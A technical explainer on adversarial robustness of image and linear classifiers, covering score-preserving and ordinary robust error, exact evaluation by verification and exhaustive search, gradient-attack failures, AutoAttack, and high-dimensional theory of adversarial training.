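score-preserving robust error at ε = ordinary robust error at ρε.

An adversary who cannot change the ground-truth score is thus exactly as harmful as an unrestricted adversary with a smaller budget. In the 101-coordinate example, ρ is 0.6 for l2, so a score-preserving attack of length 2 matches an unrestricted attack of length 1.2. For l-infinity, ρ is 0.88, and for l1 it is 0.075.

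Their statement assumes a fixed linear classifier, Gaussian inputs with mean zero, noiseless labels from a linear ground truth, and scores that vary under both weight vectors. The equality needs fewer assumptions, because both attacks subtract a constant from every margin, and the two constants, εD and ρε‖w‖_q, are equal. It therefore holds for any input distribution, apart from ties at a margin of exactly zero, so it applies to the 101-coordinate example even though the first coordinate isn't Gaussian.

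The same result contains an inequality that does depend on the Gaussian assumption:

ρ × (ordinary robust error at ε) ≤ score-preserving robust error at ε.

For mean-zero Gaussian inputs labelled without noise, the robust error grows less than proportionally with the budget, so cutting the budget from ε to ρε leaves at least ρ times the original error. With all coordinates Gaussian and ε = 0.5, the ordinary robust error is 44.4% and the score-preserving error is 34.1%, which is above 0.6 × 44.4% = 26.7%. The bound fails in the original example, where the score-preserving error is only 2.3%, below 0.6 × 25% = 15%. The classes there are well separated, so few margins are small and the error rises sharply only at large budgets. When the data has a gap between the classes, it is therefore better to infer one error from the other by converting the budget, not the error.

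### Perfect alignment

If training recovers the signal direction exactly, w is a positive multiple of w*. Then w lies on the line through w*, so the distance D is zero. The classifier's score is the ground-truth score times a positive constant, and the adversary is not allowed to change the ground-truth score. Therefore, no score-preserving attack exists for any input with a nonzero score, however large the budget.

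However, an attack along the signal now has the largest possible effect for a weight vector of that length, because w lies entirely along the signal. In the 101-coordinate example, w = (1, 0, …, 0) gives every input a margin of 3. An attack of length 2 along the signal reduces the margin to 1 but changes no predictions. An adversary with a budget above 3 can flip every prediction, but doing so also changes the true class.

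When inputs lie arbitrarily close to the true boundary, even a perfect classifier has a positive robust error. Donhauser and colleagues draw inputs from a standard Gaussian and let the first coordinate decide the label. With an l-infinity budget of 0.1, the adversary can move about 8% of inputs across the true boundary. Under ordinary robust error, all of these count as errors for the perfect classifier, but its score-preserving robust error is zero. The classifier that Tanay and Griffin trained on half-black and half-white images is a case of near-perfect alignment.

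Signal-directed attacks cause zero loss only if w·u = 0, but then the classifier does not use the signal and does no better than guessing on the toy distribution.

### Strong adversarial examples

Shi and Ding had proposed an intermediate definition in 2019. They wanted to exclude perturbations that change the class for a person as well, such as one that turns a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat. For two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ they take the signal direction to be that of μ and give the adversary two limits, an overall budget ε and a cap c on movement along the signal. A *strong adversarial example* of x is an x′ that the classifier assigns to the other class and that satisfies

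‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε and |(x′ − x)·μ|/‖μ‖₂ ≤ c.

The unrestricted l2 attack moves the input by ε cos θ along the signal. If the cap allows that much, nothing changes. Otherwise the adversary moves as far along the signal as the cap allows and spends the rest of the budget on w_⊥, so that

drop = ‖w‖₂ ( b cos θ + √(ε² − b²) sin θ ), with b the smaller of c and ε cos θ.

A cap of zero gives the score-preserving attack, and a cap of ε cos θ or more gives the ordinary one. In the 101-coordinate example at length 2, the robust error is 2.3% with a cap of 0, 8.1% with a cap of 0.5, 17.5% with a cap of 1, and 25% with a cap of 1.6 or more. A small allowance along the signal helps the adversary a lot because it uses very little of the budget for moving across the signal.

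Shi and Ding illustrate the definition with images of 19 by 19 grey cells in which only the centre cell carries any signal. The class means are 4 standard deviations either side of zero, the budget is 5.7 and the cap is 1.2. An ordinary attack on their SVM changes the centre cell, and a person who knew the rule would change their answer too. A strong adversarial example leaves the centre cell nearly as it was and changes the other 360 slightly. For the ideal classifier, which points exactly along μ, their formulas give an ordinary robust error of 95.5% at these settings and a strong-adversarial error of 0.26%. The strong-adversarial error is lower because the attack can reduce this classifier's margin only by the cap, and the rest of the budget has no effect.

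A trained classifier does much worse than the ideal one by this measure. Its drop includes a term close to ε sin θ, and Shi and Ding let ε grow like √d, so the angle has to shrink faster than 1/√d for the term to vanish. With the means 2 standard deviations from zero, the same overall budget and a cap of 0.6, a tilt of 8 degrees leaves the standard error almost unchanged, at 2.4% instead of 2.3%, but raises the strong-adversarial error from 8.1% to 27.5%. (In a simplified formula for the *ordinary* robust error, Shi and Ding multiply the budget by cos θ, which gives the error under a signal-directed attack. Their general formula is correct.)

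Shi and Ding reduced the SVM's error on the centre-cell data to close to that of the ideal classifier by keeping the ten largest weights and setting the others to zero. The method stopped working when they spread the same signal evenly over all 361 coordinates, because it relied on knowing that the signal was sparse in those coordinates. They take this as evidence that strong-adversarial robustness requires human knowledge about the problem.

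### Which definition for which question

Researchers often want to know how many inputs an adversary can make the classifier get wrong without changing their true class. Neither restricted measure gives this directly, but score-preserving robust error gives a lower bound and ordinary robust error gives an upper bound. How useful these bounds are depends on the data.

In the 101-coordinate example, the upper bound is exact. No perturbation shorter than 3 can change the true class, so at length 2 a label-preserving adversary can make the same attacks as an unrestricted one, and the robust error is 25%. The score-preserving figure of 2.3% is too low by a factor of eleven. With all coordinates Gaussian and a budget of 0.5, the ordinary robust error does include some perturbations that cross the true boundary. A label-preserving adversary is then equivalent to Shi and Ding's, with the cap for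 each input equal to its distance from the true boundary. The robust error, computed numerically, is 43.1%, much nearer the upper bound of 44.4% than the lower bound of 34.1%, because the cap only matters for inputs very close to the true boundary.

So for small budgets the ordinary robust error is the better estimate of label-preserving vulnerability. It becomes misleading when the budget is comparable to the distance between the classes, and Shi and Ding's case against it relies on budgets of that size. They altered a handwritten 1 by hand until a person would no longer read it as a 1, using a perturbation slightly shorter than one that fools a deep network. A classifier robust at that distance would have to label both the original and the altered image a 1. They also say that ordinary adversarial examples should not be a concern in practice. This goes too far, because at smaller budgets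 the attack can use the signal direction heavily without changing which class a person would assign.

Score-preserving robust error is better suited to diagnosis. Any rise in it above the standard error comes from weight the classifier has put on directions irrelevant to the label, so a perfectly aligned classifier shows no rise. It can therefore distinguish a flaw in what the classifier learned from the effect of some inputs being near the boundary. Signal-directed attacks measure how well the classifier performs when the evidence for the class gets weaker, as when blur or poor light obscures the object in a photograph.

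Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is conservative and suggest relaxing it to allow a small change in the ground-truth score. For a linear ground truth, limiting that change is equivalent to Shi and Ding's cap, up to scale. Someone would still have to choose the cap, and the example above shows how sensitive the result is to that choice.

All of the restricted measures also require knowing w*, whereas an ordinary norm-ball attack requires only the learned classifier and the labels. Donhauser and colleagues point out that in noiseless linear regression, training against perturbations orthogonal to the ground truth gives the learner the ground truth's direction, and simply recovers it. The true weight vector is unknown for real images, so when Vilucchio and colleagues tested their measures on handwritten digits, they first fitted a linear classifier to random features of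 the images and used its predictions as the true labels.

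## Computing worst-case attacks for evaluation

The formulas for the drop in margin ignore the limits on pixel values and apply only to linear classifiers. For images and for neural networks, an algorithm has to find the worst perturbation, and the accuracy of the measured robust error depends on how well it does so.

An evaluation is exact if, for every test input, it either produces an allowed perturbation that causes an error or proves that none exists. A failed search is not such a proof, because a better search might succeed. If the evaluator checks that each perturbation is allowed and causes an error, a weak search can understate the robust error on the test set but not overstate it.

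This exactness applies to each input separately. The test set is still a sample, so its error rate differs a little from the true one. In their linear experiments, Clarysse and colleagues draw a million test points, which limits the standard deviation of the measured error rate to at most 0.05 percentage points.

### Linear classifiers inside a box

If every pixel must stay between 0 and 1, its current value limits how far an attack can push it toward misclassification. For a +1 input, the attack can lower a pixel with a positive weight by at most its brightness x_i and raise a pixel with a negative weight by at most 1 − x_i.

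Restricting pixels to their valid range adds little difficulty under an l-infinity budget, because each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. The worst perturbation moves each pixel by ε or by the distance left before it reaches the limit of its range, whichever is smaller. Clipping the usual sign attack to the pixel range gives exactly this perturbation.

For an l2 budget clipping is not enough, because the pixels share the budget. When one pixel reaches its limit, the adversary can spend what is left on the others. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derive the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision hyperplane inside the box. Each pixel changes by −λyw_i, or by its full room if that is smaller, with one multiplier λ for the whole image. The algorithm finds λ as follows:

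1. For each pixel with a nonzero weight, divide its room by |w_i|. This is the value of λ at which the pixel reaches its limit.
2. Sort these values from smallest to largest.
3. Go through the list, computing the total drop in margin at each value, until the drop is at least as large as the margin.
4. Between two neighbouring values the drop is a linear function of λ, so solve one linear equation for the λ at which it equals the margin.

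Sorting takes most of the time, so the cost grows only as d log d.

In a three-pixel example, x = (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) has label +1, and the classifier has weights (3, 2, 1) and a bias of −1.2, which gives a margin of 1. The three pixels reach zero at λ = 0.033, 0.25 and 0.9. At λ = 0.25 the margin has fallen by 1.55, which is more than 1, so the required λ lies between 0.033 and 0.25. In that range, the first pixel contributes a fixed 0.3 to the drop and the other two together contribute 5λ. Setting 0.3 + 5λ = 1 gives λ = 0.14 and the perturbation (−0.1, −0.28, −0.14), which has length 0.33.

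The other two norms also need only a sort. An l1 adversary uses up the pixels in order of weight, moving each to its limit until the margin is gone. An l-infinity adversary needs the smallest t for which moving every pixel by t, or by its room if that is smaller, removes the margin. (The last line of Hein and Andriushchenko's printed l-infinity algorithm swaps the cases of positive and negative weights. Their lemma has them the right way round.)

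| Norm | Distance without the box | Distance inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| l2 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| l-infinity | 0.17 | 0.23 |

If an evaluator ignores the box, some of the adversarial images are not valid images, and the measured robust error is too high. Clipping the unrestricted l2 attack afterwards gives an error that is too low. With a budget of 0.4, the clipped attack on the three-pixel image leaves a margin of 0.17, so the image appears safe even though a perturbation of length 0.33 causes a misclassification. The clipped attack first succeeds at a nominal budget of 0.52.

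Sometimes no image lies on the other side of the hyperplane. Moving every pixel to its limit in the harmful direction tests for this, because it takes the input to the corner of the box with the lowest margin. If the margin there is positive, the input is safe at every budget. With a bias of +0.2, for instance, the three-pixel classifier gives even a completely black image a positive score.

A score-preserving attack inside a box must also satisfy w*·δ = 0, so sorting alone no longer finds the optimum. The problem is a linear program for l1 and l-infinity budgets and a convex quadratic program for l2, and standard solvers can find the optimum to within numerical tolerance.

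### Several classes

A linear classifier with more than two classes has a weight vector w_j for each class j, computes a score s_j for each, and picks the class with the highest score. If it picks class c, the adversary wins by raising any rival's score to s_c. Each rival has its own hyperplane, where its score equals s_c. Without a box, the distance to the nearest hyperplane is

min over j ≠ c of (s_c − s_j) / ‖w_c − w_j‖_q.

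The smallest perturbation that changes the prediction may lead to a class other than the runner-up. Suppose the scores are 5, 4 and 3, and the top class's weight vector differs from the runner-up's by a vector of length 1 and from the third class's by a vector of length 4. Dividing each score gap by the corresponding length gives l2 distances of 1 to the runner-up and 0.5 to the third class. An evaluation that tests only the runner-up would treat this input as safe at a budget of 0.7, even though an attack toward the third class would succeed.

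When inputs are restricted to a box, the evaluator solves the sorting problem once per rival class and keeps the smallest distance. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) gives a shortcut for when there are many hyperplanes. The box can only increase a distance, so the unrestricted distances, which are quick to compute, are lower bounds. The evaluator sorts them, solves the box problems in that order, smallest first, and stops when the smallest box distance so far is below the next unrestricted distance. Typically only a very small fraction of the box problems need solving. In the same paper, including the box raised the guaranteed distances by 20% on average.

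### Trying every perturbation

If the adversary has only a few options, the evaluator can try them all. This needs no assumption about the classifier, so it works for deep networks as well as linear models. Clarysse and colleagues evaluate their three image attacks this way.

In the mask attack, the adversary sets a 2 by 2 square of pixels to black in an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The square fits in 31 × 31 = 961 positions. Clarysse and colleagues report that trying them all takes 900 forward passes (runs of the network on one input) per image, or between 9 and 10 million for the full test set of 10,000 images. This search is practical once, after training, but not at every training step. During training, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, add up its absolute values within each possible square, and try only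 the few squares with the largest totals, usually four.

A linear classifier makes the mask search much cheaper, because blacking out a square removes y Σ w_i x_i from the margin, summed over the covered pixels. A table of cumulative sums of w_i x_i gives this total for any square with four look-ups. Clarysse and colleagues instead ran through every window when they applied logistic regression to 200 by 200 images of hand gestures, and they describe their search as rather slow. (Their printed formula for the best position adds up the weights alone. The worst mask also depends on the label and on the brightness of the pixels underneath.)

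The motion-blur attack smears a bird horizontally without changing the background. The blur kernel is an M by M grid with 1/M in each entry of the middle row and zeros elsewhere, so a larger M gives a longer smear. The evaluation covers every M from 1 to 15 because a network's loss may not rise steadily with M, which means the longest smear may not be the worst. The extra checks take little compute.

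Masks and kernel sizes form finite sets, so trying every member gives an exact answer. In the lighting attack, the adversary adds a constant a between −0.3 and 0.3 to the bird's pixels, clips them to the allowed range and pastes the bird back. Because a can take infinitely many values, Clarysse and colleagues test 65 evenly spaced ones, about 0.009 apart. They rightly call the result approximate, since a network could be correct at two neighbouring values and wrong somewhere between them.

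A bound on how fast the margin can change extends the check to values of a between grid points. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of a, it can fall at most 0.0047L below its value at the nearest grid point, so any image whose margin exceeds that amount at all 65 levels is provably safe. The grid is unnecessary for a linear classifier, because the margin is piecewise linear in a and its slope changes only where some pixel reaches 0 or 1. Its minimum therefore lies at one of those points or at an end of the range.

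Exhaustive search works for these attacks because each has at most two free parameters. It would be infeasible for an attack that varied all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image independently, because with 65 levels for each value, the number of candidates would have more than 5,000 digits.

### Proofs for networks

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs its input z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* that such a network divides the input space into convex regions with flat sides and applies a single affine function, a linear map plus a constant, within each region. Each region corresponds to one pattern of units switched on or off. Finding the worst l-infinity perturbation within a region is a linear program, but the number of regions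 can be very large. If 100 units could each be on or off within the perturbation ball, there may be up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰.

Mixed-integer programming represents each choice with a variable a that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose that z must lie between l < 0 and u > 0 for every allowed input. Four inequalities then force h to equal the unit's output:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

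The constraints give h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. A unit whose input has the same sign throughout the ball doesn't need the variable a. A smaller budget fixes the sign for more units, so it usually makes the problem easier.

A branch-and-bound solver first lets each on/off variable a take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation allows every solution to the original problem and more, so its minimum margin is a lower bound on the true one. If the bound is positive, the input is safe. Otherwise the solver tests the perturbation it has found on the actual network. If the perturbation doesn't cause an error, the solver picks a unit whose state isn't yet fixed, splits the problem into one case with the unit on and one with it off, and repeats. It stops when it finds a working attack, proves the input safe or runs out of time. If some inputs time out, the true robust error is at least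 the share of inputs with a known error, and at most that share plus the share left unresolved.

Finding the smallest adversarial perturbation is NP-hard for neural networks, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, considered mixed-integer programming too computationally demanding for large, normally trained networks. Verification has since gained an annual competition and common file formats for networks and the properties to prove. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The tools ran on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to finalise their settings before the organisers published the final test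 problems.

One can also prove safety without settling every on-off choice, but the resulting bound is looser. Hein and Andriushchenko extend the linear distance formula to smooth networks by replacing its fixed denominator, ‖w_c − w_j‖_q, with the largest norm of the corresponding difference of gradients anywhere in a ball around the input. They cap the result at the ball's radius, and the network's prediction cannot change within that distance. The guaranteed distance is exact for linear classifiers but can be far below the true distance for networks, so it gives an upper bound on the robust error. On networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, bounding the gradients near each input instead of over the whole input space gave guarantees up to eight times as large.

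### Why gradient attacks miss errors

For networks too large to verify, researchers mostly use gradient attacks. The most common is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the input or at a random point nearby, takes a step that increases the loss, moves the result back into the perturbation set if the step went outside, and repeats. Every misclassified point it finds is a robust error, so PGD gives a lower bound on the robust error. The bound can be very loose, even for a linear classifier.

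For the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to an input with margin m is

−y w / (1 + e^m).

The gradient of the logistic loss always points in the direction that reduces the margin m fastest, but its size shrinks exponentially as m grows. Many programs compute the gradient's scaling factor, 1/(1 + e^m), as 1 − p, where p is the computed probability of the correct class. In single-precision arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once m passes about 17, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move the input.

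Multiplying the tilted classifier (0.8, 0.6) by 100 changes none of its predictions, so its robust error on the two-dimensional toy distribution is still 33.8% at an l2 budget of 0.55. But all the margins are now 100 times as large, and PGD that starts at the original inputs can flip only inputs whose margin was below about 0.17 before the scaling. The measured robust error is therefore about 15%. This can also happen without anyone rescaling the weights, because gradient descent on separable data slowly increases the norm of w for as long as training continues.

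Croce and Hein found an extreme case in a published CIFAR-10 defence, a 110-layer network that they attacked with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Dividing all the network's class scores by a million restores the gradients without changing its predictions.

| Attack | Measured robust error |
|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy, original network | 9.8% |
| PGD, scores divided by 10⁶, step ε/10 | 87.1% |
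| PGD, scores divided by 10⁶, step ε/2 | 97.5% |
| FAB | 99.7% |

Cross-entropy extends the logistic loss to several classes. The two middle rows differ only in step size, so even with working gradients, a poor step size made the measured error about ten percentage points too low.

FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, doesn't use a loss function. At each step it replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, finds the rival class with the nearest hyperplane, and projects onto that hyperplane inside the pixel box, using the sorting method above. The first projection gives the exact minimum for a linear classifier, but FAB repeats the process for a network because the hyperplane is only an approximation. Each new point is a weighted average of two projections, one of the current point and one of the original input, which keeps the search near the original input.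 Whenever FAB crosses the boundary, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original input and searches for a closer adversarial point. Because FAB searches for the smallest perturbation, one run gives the robust error at every budget, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each.

DeepFool, an earlier attack, also projects onto linear approximations, but it clips to the pixel range afterwards and stops at the first misclassified point. In Croce and Hein's l2 tests on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five budgets each, the average robust error was 43.9% under DeepFool, 55.1% under PGD and 64.4% under FAB. PGD and FAB were each run with 100 restarts. But PGD did slightly better than FAB on larger photographs, for both l2 and l-infinity budgets.

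### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into AutoAttack, a fixed test with no settings for the user to tune. Two of the four use Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step length. Auto-PGD begins with steps of 2ε to explore the whole perturbation set. At scheduled checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step length and restarts from the best point so far.

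One Auto-PGD run uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (a logit is a class score). If z_y is the score of the correct class, the basic form of this loss is

−(z_y − highest rival score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

With scores of 10, 7 and 2, and the first class correct, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −3/8. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it unchanged, while the cross-entropy falls from 0.05 to practically zero. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, and the version AutoAttack uses, which aims at a chosen wrong class, needs at least four. For a binary classifier, a simple alternative is to follow the gradient of the margin, which is never zero in a linear model.

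The other two attacks are FAB and Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's scores, not its gradients. AutoAttack counts an input as an error if any of the four attacks succeeds. Using all four matters because each falls short of the best single attack on some models, by as much as 89 percentage points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and 12 for Auto-PGD with the scale-free loss.

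Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defences. In 48 cases it found a higher robust error than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in 8. In the remaining case, the robust error it found was 0.03 points lower than that found by a PGD attack with 180 restarts, which needed much more compute.

Such gaps can reverse a comparison between training methods. One CIFAR-10 defence had a published robust error of 31.3%, compared with 53.0% for an adversarially trained network from 2018. The newer defence had a robust error of 63.6% under AutoAttack, and the older network had 56.0%. An experiment that compares standard with adversarial training could also rank the two methods wrongly if its attack works better on one of the trained models.

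AutoAttack also gives only a lower bound on robust error. Judging how far that bound is from the true error requires a proven upper bound, which was available for one of the 49 models. This model is an MNIST network trained to make its robustness easy to certify, and the l-infinity budget is 0.3.

| Source of the figure | Robust error |
|---|---|
| FAB | 3.16% |
| Paper that introduced the model | 3.62% |
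| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 4.68% |
| Auto-PGD, scale-free loss | 5.12% |
| Square Attack | 6.03% |
| AutoAttack, all four combined | 6.04% |
| Proved upper limit | 6.68% |

The true robust error on the test set lies between 6.04% and 6.68%, so AutoAttack missed at most 0.64 points. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy missed between 1.4 and 2.0 points, more than a fifth of the errors, on the same model, whose gradients had not vanished. Because this model was trained with certification in mind, the gap between the error found by attacks and the certified upper bound may be wider on ordinary networks. Random search was the most effective attack on all nine MNIST models.

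AutoAttack's fixed settings limit its targeted attacks to the nine rival classes with the highest scores. These are all the rivals in CIFAR-10, but only 9 of the 999 in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The easiest target may not be among them, since the linear example showed that it need not have a high score. AutoAttack's component attacks were also chosen by human judgement. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces that judgement with a greedy search, which starts from an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that give the largest improvement per extra step. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the resulting ensemble gave a better evaluation than recent attacks while using few gradient computations.

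Defences that add randomness can give different predictions for the same input on different runs, which makes a single gradient unreliable. Croce and Hein therefore average 20 gradients at each step of the attack. One randomised defence had a reported robust error of 52.4%, but its robust error turned out to be about 90%.

### A procedure for linear models

With a linear classifier there is no reason to rely on a gradient attack for the final figure. The following steps give the exact robust error on a test set:

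1. Write down the perturbation set in full: the norm and budget, the pixel range, any forbidden directions, and whether the adversary may leave the input unchanged.
2. Compute the margin of every unperturbed input. The share with a negative margin is the standard error.
3. For each correctly classified input, compute the exact distance to the decision boundary and count an error if it is within the budget. Without a box, divide the margin by the dual norm of w. With a box, use the sorting algorithm, and with several classes, repeat it for every rival. For a finite set such as mask positions, try every member instead.
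4. Test the perturbations on the classifier itself. One that goes slightly past the computed distance should change the prediction, and one that stops slightly short should not. This catches most sign errors and misplaced biases.
5. Run PGD on the margin as a cross-check. If it finds an error on an input that step 3 declared safe, there is a bug in one of the two programs. If it finds fewer errors, the shortfall shows how much the same settings miss on a problem with a known answer, before anyone uses them on a network.
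6. Report the size of the test set with the result. For a robust error of 33.8% on 1,000 inputs, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

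## Robust error of trained classifiers in high dimensions

A classifier's weight vector depends on its training set, but when the number of samples n and the dimension d are both large, its robust error varies little from one training set to another. Theorists therefore let n and d grow together at a fixed sample ratio α = n/d. In this limit they can compute a trained classifier's exact error, even though the classifier never has enough data to recover the ground truth.

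### Three numbers that determine the errors

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and the label depends on x only through the ground-truth score w*·x. A test input then affects the error only through two numbers, w*·x and w·x. These are jointly Gaussian, so their variances and covariance describe them completely. An attack subtracts the same amount from every margin, which adds one more quantity. If w* is scaled so that the ground-truth score has variance 1, three numbers remain:

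- m = w*ᵀΣw/d, the alignment of w with the ground truth
- Q = wᵀΣw/d, the squared length of w in the data's geometry, which is also the variance of the learned score
- A = wᵀMw/d, the squared length of w in the attack's geometry, for an ellipsoidal attack with matrix M

Scores here are divided by √d to keep them of order 1. Taheri and colleagues show that, for a norm ball, the dual norm of w replaces √A. In high dimensions, each of these numbers is a sum of small contributions from many coordinates, so the randomness of the training set averages out and each number converges to a fixed value.

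Tanner and colleagues give both parts of the robust error in terms of these numbers. Their formulas are equivalent to

standard error = θ/π, where cos θ = m / √((1 + s²)Q),

boundary error = 2 ∫₀^κ φ(ν) Φ(ν cot θ) dν, where κ = ε√(A/Q).

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise added to the ground-truth score before it becomes a label, and φ is the standard normal density. Without label noise, θ is the angle between w and w* under the inner product defined by the data covariance, and the two classifiers disagree on a fraction θ/π of inputs. Label noise increases θ, so even a classifier with w = w* makes some errors.

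In the second formula, ν is the distance of an input's score from zero, in standard deviations of the score. The density φ(ν) gives the share of inputs at that distance, and the factor 2 covers both sides of the boundary. The term Φ(ν cot θ) is the fraction of those inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack. The upper limit κ is the farthest the attack can move a score, in the same units.

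The simplest case has uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, noiseless labels and an l2 attack. A and Q are then equal, so κ = ε. The table uses ε = 0.5.

| Angle between w and w* | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error | Score-preserving robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 25.0% | 22.8% | 47.8% | 40.7% |
| 36.9° (the tilted classifier) | 20.5% | 23.9% | 44.4% | 34.1% |
| 18° | 10.0% | 28.9% | 38.9% | 17.3% |
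| 0° | 0% | 38.3% | 38.3% | 0% |

Boundary error rises as w turns towards w*, because more of the inputs near the boundary start out right and can therefore be lost. Tanner and colleagues conclude that the learner has to balance the two errors against each other. In the table, though, the robust error falls all the way down. Differentiating the two formulas at fixed κ gives

d(robust error)/dθ = (1/π) exp(−κ² / (2 sin²θ)),

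which is never negative. Better alignment therefore never raises the robust error unless it also changes the attack's reach. A real trade-off requires some directions where the attack is strong relative to the variance of the data, so that the learner can lower A/Q by turning away from w*.

### What training does to the three numbers

Tanner and colleagues study adversarial training against an ellipsoid with matrix M_train, which they call the defence matrix, and add a ridge penalty λ‖w‖₂²/2 to the loss. They predict the result of training without running it by solving eight equations in eight unknowns. Four depend on the loss and the training budget, and the other four depend on the penalty and on how the data variance, the defence and the ground truth are spread over the directions.

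The second group shows how the defence changes w. In a direction with data variance ψ and defence strength Δ, the systematic part of the learned weight is the true weight times a factor proportional to

ψ / (λ + Vψ + PΔ),

where V and P are two of the unknowns, and P is zero in standard training. Sampling noise comes on top of this. Adversarial training therefore acts much like an extra ridge penalty on the defended directions, with a strength that the equations determine.

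The theory agrees closely with simulations in 1,000 dimensions. Taheri and colleagues derived exact errors for l2 and l-infinity training by a different method and found close agreement in as few as 200 dimensions. Both proofs assume Gaussian inputs, but experiments by Taheri and colleagues suggest that the results extend to other distributions with similarly light tails.

### One kind of feature or several

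Tanner and colleagues introduce the block feature model to study data in which some features are easier to attack than others. The model divides the coordinates into blocks, and all coordinates in a block share a data variance ψ, an attack strength Υ, a defence strength Δ and a typical size of ground-truth weight. (The paper's prose swaps the meanings of Υ and Δ, but the definitions here match its equations.) The features' usefulness is the average of y w*·x/√d, and their robustness is the same average after the worst attack on the ground truth. Usefulness mainly sets the level at which the standard error flattens out as the amount of data grows, and robustness does the same for the boundary error.

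With a single block and enough data, adversarial training makes almost no difference to error. Tanner and colleagues prove that, for large α, the robust error after adversarial training with any fixed budget differs from the robust error after standard training by at most a constant divided by α. The same holds for the standard error. In a single block, the attack and the data have the same geometry, so A/Q equals the ratio Υ/ψ however the classifier is trained. Training can change only the angle, and with enough data both methods learn the right angle. The remaining robust error can still be large, as in the table above, where it is 38.3%.

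With two blocks, the learner can choose how much to rely on each. Suppose half the coordinates are strong, with variance 4, and half are weak, with variance 1/4, and each half contributes equally to the ground-truth score. The weak coordinates then need weights four times as large as the strong ones, so 94% of A comes from the weak block when w = w*. The next table covers classifiers that keep the true weights on the strong block and shrink those on the weak block, again without label noise and against an l2 attack.

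| Weight kept on the weak block | Standard error | Robust error, ε = 0.1 | Robust error, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 11.6% | 53.4% |
| 80% | 3.5% | 10.9% | 48.7% |
| 50% | 10.2% | 14.7% | 38.9% |
| 0% | 25.0% | 27.0% | 35.8% |

At the larger budget, dropping the weak features gives the lowest robust error of the four, even though it produces a standard error of 25%. At the smaller budget, shrinking them slightly is the best choice in the table. A slight tilt does not increase robust error because the inputs it newly misclassifies are so close to the boundary that the attack would have flipped them anyway.

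Tanner and colleagues compared three ways of dividing a fixed amount of defence between two such blocks: mostly to the robust features, evenly, or mostly to the non-robust ones. With plentiful data, more protection for the non-robust features raised the standard error and lowered the boundary error. The robust error rose in some cases and fell in others.

They recommend the even defence as a good default. It already protects weak features most, because the shrinkage depends on the ratio of Δ to ψ. In the example, with P/V = 0.25 and unlimited data, the strong block keeps 94% of its weight under an even defence and the weak block keeps 50%. The even defence worked well in their experiments on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, as did a defence inversely proportional to the variance in each direction.

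### Harmless and costly directions

Tanner and colleagues also varied the direction of the attack relative to the ground truth w*, with plenty of data and the same matrix for training and testing. When the strongest attack directions were orthogonal to w* on average, the robust error fell as the training budget increased. With a large enough training budget, the boundary error reached zero and the robust error equaled the standard error. Because w* has no weight in those directions, removing the learned weight there does not reduce accuracy.

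When the strongest attack direction was aligned with w*, there was a trade-off, because the learner needs weight in that direction to classify but the same weight lets the attack lower the margin. The robust error was lowest at an intermediate training budget, which a practitioner would have to find by cross-validation. These experiments had many samples per dimension. Clarysse and colleagues show that with few samples, training against an aligned attack can lead to higher robust error than standard training.

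A score-preserving attack is the extreme case of an orthogonal attack, and Vilucchio and colleagues calculate how often it succeeds against a trained classifier. For uncorrelated inputs, the ordinary l2 attack lowers the margin in proportion to √Q (they write τ for Q). The score-preserving attack lowers it in proportion to √(Q − m²), the length of the part of w orthogonal to w*. With almost no data, m is close to zero, so the two attacks are equally strong. As α increases, both errors fall, but the score-preserving error falls faster. The first table shows the same pattern, with the ordinary robust error falling by about a fifth between 45° and 18° and the score-preserving error by more than half.

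Better training generally can't reduce the score-preserving error to zero at a finite α. Vilucchio and colleagues distinguish misalignment caused by a poor learning method from misalignment that remains even with the best method. When the true weights come from a continuous distribution, the best possible method's standard error shrinks like 1/α but never reaches zero. If the true weights are known to be sparse or to take only a few values, however, exact recovery can become possible above a critical α.

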